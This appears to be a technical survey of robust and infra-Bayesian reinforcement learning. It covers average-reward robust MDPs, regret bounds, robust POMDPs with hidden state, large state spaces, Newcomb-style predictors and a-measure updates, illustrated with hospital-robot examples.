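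A stationary policy guesses 1 with the same probability x in every round. If x is positive, nature always picks 0, and the learner eventually gets stuck with reward 0 forever. If x is zero, nature always picks 1, and the learner never scores. So no stationary policy guarantees more than 0. A learner that tracks nature's past choices can guarantee an average reward arbitrarily close to 1/2, but not 1/2 itself. When the sets are instead rectangular by state-action pair, some stationary deterministic policy is always optimal.

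### Balls around a nominal model

Lu, Chen and Si (2026) prove in *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* that the robust equation has a solution for a TV ball of any positive radius, even if the nominal model contains traps. The traps are still harmful. With a radius of ρ = 0.1, nature can move the robot from the ward to the empty wing with probability 0.1 at every step and then leave it there, so the robust average is 0 from every state and every policy is optimal. The ward's bias is only 10 higher than the empty wing's, which agrees with a general limit of 1/ρ on the span for TV balls.

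For KL balls that are rectangular by state-action pair, Lu, Chen and Si assume that the nominal model is weakly communicating and that the radius is below ln(1/(1 − P_min)), which is about 0.01 when P_min = 0.01. With a larger radius, the ball could include a model in which a rare transition has probability zero. If that transition was the only way out of some group of states, those states would become a trap.

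Chen, Wang and Si (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first finite-sample guarantee for this objective, under the strong assumption of uniform ergodicity, which means that the influence of the starting state fades quickly under every policy. Lu, Chen and Si need only the conditions above. Their algorithm applies the standard simulator method for discounted rewards, with n draws per state-action pair and γ = 1 − 1/√n. For n = 10,000, γ is 0.99. Discounting distorts the average reward by an amount of order span/√n, and the sampling error shrinks at the same rate. To find a policy whose robust average is within ε of the best, the algorithm needs on the order of

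SA · span² / (P_min² ε²)

draws, up to logarithmic factors.

For TV balls, Lu, Chen and Si cite a bound by Yang, Chen and Chi that is often much smaller:

SA · (span + ρ · span²) / ε²

It requires the unichain condition, meaning every policy settles into a single group of recurring states. With ρ = 0.2, a span of 5 and P_min = 0.01, the first bound is 250,000 SA/ε² and the second is 10 SA/ε². For KL balls, the span can be exponential in the number of states. In an example with 10 states and a smallest transition probability of 1/2, the span is at least 1,022.

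All these sample sizes assume a simulator, in which trying each locked door once shows where it leads. They therefore imply nothing about the regret of a robot that cannot undo its first choice.

### Regret when nature changes and nothing resets

Wang and Si's 2026 theorem applies to a learner that does not know the kernel, but it requires nature to keep that kernel fixed forever. Their 2025 theorem allows nature to change its choice at every step, but it concerns a planner who knows the transition set. Neither theorem bounds the regret of a learner that does not know the set and faces a changing nature. The 2025 paper cites Wei, Hong and Lu's 2017 work on online learning in stochastic games.

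If there are no traps, one can derive a crude bound from Appel and Kosoy's episodic theorem by cutting a run of T steps into blocks of H steps and treating each block as an episode. Each block begins where the last one ended, which is equivalent to adding a first step at which nature may choose any state. If the robust average-reward equation has a solution, its optimal policy guarantees a total reward of at least Hα − span in every block. The learner's regret against Tα is therefore at most its episodic regret over T/H episodes plus span · T/H.

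For rewards of up to 1 per step, the episodic regret is of order H²√(T/H), ignoring S, A and logarithms. With H of order T^(1/5), both terms are of order T^(4/5). A direct analysis might well improve this exponent, since √T is achievable when nature keeps one kernel. The argument fails for the room with two doors, where no finite span bounds the reward lost by starting a block in the wrong place.

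## Hidden state, large state spaces and environments that react to the policy

The regret bounds for robust MDPs assume that the learner sees the current state, that it can visit each state many times, and that nature reacts only to what the learner has done. A real hospital robot can't see behind closed doors, its camera may never produce the same image twice, and the staff plan around how they expect it to behave. Infra-Bayesianism has definitions general enough to cover hidden state and large state spaces, and some tools for environments that react to the policy, but far fewer results about how fast a learner can improve.

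### Laws, supra-MDPs and learnability

In Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* (2025), a series of introductory posts, the hypotheses are crisp causal laws. An environment μ assigns a distribution over the next observation to every history and action. Together with a policy π, it determines a distribution μ^π over infinite histories. A crisp causal law Λ starts from a set E of environments and assigns a credal set to each policy:

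Λ(π) = closed convex hull of { μ^π : μ ∈ E }

This is a set-valued model in which a single action is a policy for the entire future.

A supra-MDP is a robust MDP with closed convex sets that are rectangular by state-action pair, where nature's choice may depend on the whole history. The name "supra" comes from Gelb's use of losses, for which the worst case is a supremum. Every supra-MDP generates a crisp causal law, but not every crisp causal law comes from a supra-MDP.

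Two variants replace the visible state with observations. In a supra-RDP (RDP stands for regular decision process), the learner can work out the state from its history. For example, the state might record whether the robot got in a nurse's way two steps earlier. If the learner knows the rule for computing the state, it faces an ordinary supra-MDP, and the episodic regret bounds apply. In a supra-POMDP, the history may leave the state uncertain.

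Supra-POMDPs are exactly as expressive as crisp causal laws. A law becomes a supra-POMDP if nature picks an environment at the start and the hidden state consists of that environment and the history so far. This state space is usually infinite, so regret bounds that depend on the number of states give no guarantee for it.

A class of laws is learnable if some family of policies, one for each discount factor γ, satisfies

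maxπ′ E_Λ(π′)[U] − E_Λ(πγ)[U] → 0 as γ → 1

for every law Λ in the class. Here U is the discounted reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and E is the lower expectation. The definition does not require any particular rate. Regret that shrinks as slowly as 1/ln(1/(1 − γ)) is good enough, and it may shrink at different speeds for different laws. Power-law learnability, by contrast, requires one exponent for the whole class.

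By the main theorem, if a countable class of laws is learnable and the prior gives every law positive weight, then any policy family that maximises the prior average of the lower expectations learns the class. The proof starts with a family that learns the class. Its regret averaged over the prior tends to zero, because finitely many laws carry almost all the prior weight. The maximising family's average regret is no larger, so it also tends to zero. The maximising family's regret against any one law is at most its average regret divided by that law's weight. For example, if a law has weight 0.01 and the average regret is 0.001, the regret against that law is at most 0.1. Since each law's weight is fixed, the regret against it tends to zero as the average regret does.

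The theorem doesn't identify the learnable classes. Some classes, such as the pair of models for the room with two locking doors, are not learnable because of traps.

### Merging states

Supra-MDPs can also simplify an ordinary MDP that is too detailed to learn. Suppose the lift is free after corridor 2 with probability 0.8 by day and 0.4 at night. If the robot ignores the time of day, it can merge the two states and use the interval [0.4, 0.8]. In general, the transition set of a merged state is the closed convex hull of the distributions for the original states, with their destinations merged too. The original MDP is consistent with the merged model, so any reward guaranteed in the merged model is also guaranteed in the original. (The rewards must not depend on the distinctions that the robot ignores.)

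Merging states also works when the ignored detail is hidden. Given what the robot has seen, the chance of a free lift is a weighted average of 0.8 and 0.4, and a convex set that contains both values contains every such average. Appel and Kosoy's √T bound therefore covers some environments with hidden state, where S is the number of merged states.

The merged model gives a weaker benchmark. Suppose a fair coin decides each morning which of two corridors will have a 0.8 probability of a punctual delivery all day, while the other has 0.4. The robot makes two deliveries a day. The merged model allows any probability in [0.4, 0.8] for both corridors at all times, so it guarantees only 0.8 expected punctual deliveries per day. A planner who models the hidden coin stays in the same corridor after a success and switches after a failure. This planner expects 0.6 punctual deliveries from the first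 trip and 0.68 from the second, or 1.28 per day. A learner can have no regret against the merged model and still fall well short of 1.28.

### Robust planning with hidden state

A robust POMDP includes the hidden state in the model and allows a set of possible transition probabilities. In *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability*, Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2024) show that the model's value depends on details of how nature chooses from this set that often make no difference when the state is visible.

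Stickiness describes whether nature must keep its choice. For a delivery drone, a dented blade causes an unknown but constant drift, while wind can push the drone differently at every step. In an intermediate case, a city tries out several places for its drone detectors and eventually settles on one, after which the probability of detection is fixed.

The learner needs no memory when states are visible and the sets are rectangular by state-action pair, so the value is the same whether or not nature adapts. If the state is hidden, the learner uses memory, and nature may gain by adapting to what the learner remembers.

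For example, a robot has to guess whether the nurse on duty is in ward L or ward R, and earns 1 if it is correct. On Mondays, the nurse is always Kim, who is in ward L with a probability p chosen by nature. On Tuesdays, the nurse is Kim with probability 1/2 and otherwise Lee, who is always in ward L. The robot knows the day but not who is on duty. Each episode is equally likely to be a Monday or a Tuesday.

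If nature can choose a different p each day, it picks 1/2 on Mondays and 0 on Tuesdays. The nurse is then equally likely to be in either ward on both days, and the robot succeeds half the time. If nature has to use the same p on both days, its best choice is 1/2. The robot still succeeds half the time on Mondays, but on Tuesdays it can go to ward L and succeed with probability 3/4, so its value rises from 1/2 to 5/8. The difference is proportionally smaller in an example from Bovy and colleagues, where the value is 65½ if nature can change its choice and 66⅔ if it cannot.

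The value can also depend on whether nature sees the learner's action before choosing its own. In another of their examples, where all states are visible but the transition set isn't rectangular, the value is 30 if nature sees the action first and 150 if it doesn't. These are the same values as in matching pennies with a prize of 300, where nature must keep its probability of heads between 0.1 and 0.9.

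For a finite horizon, Bovy and colleagues prove that an optimal policy and a worst-case response always exist and form a Nash equilibrium. They left the discounted case open in 2024.

Computing the value is harder. In *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs*, Latha, Žikelić and colleagues (2026) show that robust POMDPs whose transition sets are polytopes and rectangular by state-action pair are equivalent to turn-based games in which both players may have hidden information. Their translations in both directions preserve the whole distribution of the total reward, up to a constant factor, so the equivalence also holds for risk measures such as the average over the worst 5% of outcomes.

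The table gives the difficulty of deciding whether the guaranteed expected reward exceeds a threshold.

| Objective | Hidden state |
|---|---|
| Total reward over a finite horizon | Decidable, but PSPACE-hard |
| Discounted reward | Undecidable, but the value can be approximated |
| Total reward over an infinite horizon | Undecidable |
| Long-run average reward | Undecidable |

A PSPACE-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem solvable with polynomial memory. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm answers every instance correctly. An algorithm can approximate the discounted value as closely as desired, but when the value exactly equals the threshold, no approximation is close enough to decide the comparison. When states are visible, this comparison is decidable for both discounted and long-run average rewards, and the problem lies in both NP and coNP.

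Other planners handle more kinds of goals or restrict the policies. *Solving Robust POMDPs with Omega-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2026) uses the same kind of game for goals such as visiting the pharmacy infinitely often. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concerns policies with a fixed, finite memory.

### Regret with hidden state

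No published regret bound seems to be designed for learning in an unknown robust POMDP. For ordinary POMDPs, *Achieving Õ(√T) Regret in Average-Reward POMDPs with Known Observation Models* (2025) proves a √T bound for learners that know how observations depend on the hidden state. The learner estimates a transition matrix for each action, surrounds it with a confidence region, and acts optimally for the most favourable POMDP in that region. In a robust POMDP where nature can keep changing the transition probabilities, the estimates have no fixed matrix to approach.

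No regret bound that is polynomial in H can hold for all robust POMDPs. The combination lock from the lower bound on hindsight regret shows why. In that game, the opponent draws a random string in every episode, which hides whether the learner is on the live or the dead track. If these draws are part of the environment instead, the game becomes an ordinary POMDP with four states per step. Each transition set then contains one distribution, so the maximin value is the reward of the best policy. The learner still has to find the secret string, so the exponential lower bound applies to maximin regret here, although it does not in robust MDPs. A polynomial bound therefore needs a further condition, such as observations that reveal enough about the state.

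Without such a condition, the learner can still treat each history of actions and observations as a state. It sees its own history, so Appel and Kosoy's bound for robust MDPs applies. With two actions and two observations, there are 512 histories at the fifth step. If guaranteed rewards total at most 1, the bound is about 82,000 √T, compared with 224 √T for ten visible states. Each additional step multiplies the coefficient by at least eight.

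Treating a robust POMDP as a robust MDP on histories may also lower the benchmark. In the POMDP, nature's early choices affect how likely each hidden state is later, so the sets of possible next observations after different histories are linked. The MDP on histories leaves out these links, which gives nature more freedom than it has in the POMDP.

### Large state spaces

A robot with 100 on/off sensors has 2¹⁰⁰ possible readings, or about 10³⁰. If each reading counts as a state, then with five steps and two actions the bound H√(S³AT) falls below the trivial bound T only after about 10⁹² episodes. In the proof, the learner gets information about each state from visits to that state, but this robot will hardly ever see the same reading twice.

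Robust linear bandits avoid the corresponding problem with large numbers of arms, because the bounds for IUCB and E2D depend on the dimension D_Z of the hypotheses instead of the number of arms. In 2025, Kosoy listed two extensions as future work. The first is a bound in terms of a non-linear dimension, such as the eluder dimension, which roughly measures how often a hypothesis that fits all the earlier data can still be wrong about the next action. The second is reinforcement learning with bounds that depend on dimensions instead of the numbers of states and actions.

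Kosoy cites a related result by Chen and colleagues (2022), who prove regret of roughly d√T for zero-sum games with d linear features. But their algorithm controls both players, so it does not have to handle an arbitrary opponent.

The number of states, S, does not appear in Appel and Kosoy's general theorem for E2D. In the proof for small MDPs, however, both the estimator's inaccuracy and the bound on the fuzzy DEC grow with S, because the estimator learns a separate inequality for every state and the exploration bonuses add up over all states. A version for large MDPs would have to bound the inaccuracy and the fuzzy DEC in another way.

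Linear features could make estimation easier. Suppose each state s has a known vector φ(s) of d features, and the robust value at step h is φ(s) · wₕ for an unknown vector wₕ. The inequality for the recommended action becomes

E[r + φ(s′) · wₕ₊₁] ≥ φ(s) · wₕ

All states at a step now share the same d unknown numbers. If another d numbers per step determine the recommended action in every state, 2Hd numbers describe the whole model over H steps. With five steps and 20 features, that is 200 numbers, however many states there are.

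However, a short description does not guarantee a small fuzzy DEC. For example, the robot might make 30 left-or-right turns in a building to reach one of 2³⁰ rooms, only one of which gives a reward. Thirty bits identify the right room, and RUE's inaccuracy bound is only about 26 for δ = 0.01. But a visit to a wrong room rules out only that room, so the robot needs on the order of a billion episodes. A dimension-based bound for robust MDPs therefore has to assume that data from some states are informative about many others. Linear transition probabilities serve this purpose for learners trained on a nominal model, but no adversary generates those learners' data.

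### Predictors and Newcomb's problem

Some environments respond to a policy before the learner acts on it. Aryal and colleagues give the examples of drivers who anticipate how a self-driving car will behave and users who adapt to a recommendation system. In Newcomb's problem, a standard test case, an agent can take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent box. The opaque box is full only if a predictor expected the agent to leave the transparent one.

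In Aryal and colleagues' version, the transparent box contains 1 and a full opaque box contains 10. The agent chooses a probability p of taking only the opaque box, called one-boxing. The predictor reads p and, if its accuracy is α, fills the opaque box with probability

p(2α − 1) + 1 − α

The expected reward is ten times this probability plus 1 − p, which simplifies to

(20α − 11)p + 11 − 10α

One-boxing is therefore better if α exceeds 0.55, and taking both boxes is better if α is below it.

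| Accuracy α | Reward for one-boxing | Reward for taking both |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.55 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 |

In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the infra-Bayesian agent chose the better option on both sides of the threshold. But Aryal and colleagues gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, and it did not update on its observations. Because nothing was uncertain, the worst-case rule had no effect. The agent succeeded because it evaluated whole policies, including their effect on the prediction.

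An algorithm can also learn α by treating every p as a separate action. The expected reward is linear in p, so the repeated problem is an ordinary linear bandit, for which standard algorithms achieve regret of order √T.

Hindsight regret over individual moves favours the worse policy here. Once the predictor has filled or emptied the box, taking both boxes always earns 1 more than taking one. With α = 0.9, an agent that always takes both therefore has no hindsight regret but earns 2 per round, while one that always one-boxes has a regret of 1 per round but earns 9. Aryal and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Bell and colleagues on methods that learn a value for each action. In such problems, these methods can converge only to policies that look optimal once the environment has responded to them, and they may not converge at all.

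Treating policies as actions works as long as the predictor reads only the policy for the current episode. If the predictor reads the learning algorithm, low regret may be impossible. Suppose that in one world the opaque box is always full. In another, the box is full in every round if the algorithm would never take both boxes as long as it kept finding the opaque box full. Otherwise, the box is always empty. An algorithm that never takes both boxes earns 1 less per round than it could in the first world. Any other algorithm earns at most 1 per round in the second world, where always taking only the opaque box would have earned 10. Every algorithm therefore has linear regret in at least one of the two worlds.

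The definition of a consistent environment cannot properly express the second world, because it lets the outcome depend on the current action and the past but not on what the learner would do later.

### Updates that keep the value of ruled-out branches

A learner that evaluates whole policies also needs an update rule that doesn't make it abandon a good plan halfway. It can abandon one if it updates each distribution in a credal set separately.

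Suppose a signal is green or red with probability 1/2 each. If it is red, the robot's day ends, and if it is green, the robot chooses a corridor. The credal set consists of environments A and B and all their mixtures.

| | Reward after red | Corridor 1 after green | Corridor 2 after green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment A | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Environment B | 0 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

Before the signal, a plan to use corridor 1 has an expected reward of 0.6 in A and 0.45 in B, so it guarantees 0.45. Corridor 2 would give 0.8 in A and 0.3 in B, which guarantees only 0.3, so the robot plans to use corridor 1. If the signal then turns green and the robot updates A and B separately, ignoring the red case, corridor 1 guarantees 0.2 and corridor 2 guarantees 0.6, so the robot switches to corridor 2.

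Infra-Bayesianism avoids this reversal with affine measures, or a-measures. An a-measure consists of a probability distribution μ, a scale λ ≥ 0 and an offset b ≥ 0, and assigns to a reward function f the value

λ E_μ[f] + b

An infradistribution is a set of a-measures, each a pair of a measure μ and a constant b, and its lower expectation is the smallest of their values. When an observation rules out some branches, the learner removes them from μ and adds their expected reward to b. This update requires a reward function for entire histories and a plan for the branches that did not happen.

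In the example, both environments keep a weight of 1/2 after green. Environment A also gets an offset of 0.5, because red had probability 1/2 and would have given a reward of 1. B's offset is 0. Corridor 1 is now worth 0.6 in A and 0.45 in B, the same as before the signal, and the robot keeps to its plan. A final step rescales the set so that a constant reward of 0 has value 0 and a constant reward of 1 has value 1, which doubles all the numbers here but doesn't change the choice.

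The update is linear, so it maps the corners of the set to corners and creates no new ones. Aryal and colleagues' agent can therefore store only the corners that affect lower expectations. If the set contains just one a-measure, the procedure reduces to Bayes' rule.

### Beyond crisp infradistributions

After rescaling, environment A has an offset of 1, so the updated set is no longer a set of probability distributions. Infradistributions equivalent to credal sets are called crisp, and the example shows that an update can make a crisp infradistribution non-crisp.

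The regret bounds for robust bandits cover only crisp hypotheses. *Linear Infra-Bayesian Bandits* (2024), Kosoy's post introducing the master's thesis on IUCB, describes extending them to non-crisp infradistributions as a natural open question. Appel and Kosoy's later theory is also limited to credal sets.

The existing methods test hypotheses against observed outcomes, IUCB using averages and RUE using bets. An offset represents reward from branches that did not happen, so outcome frequencies cannot confirm or refute it. An extension would first need a definition of which environments are consistent with a non-crisp hypothesis, and then a way to test that hypothesis with data.
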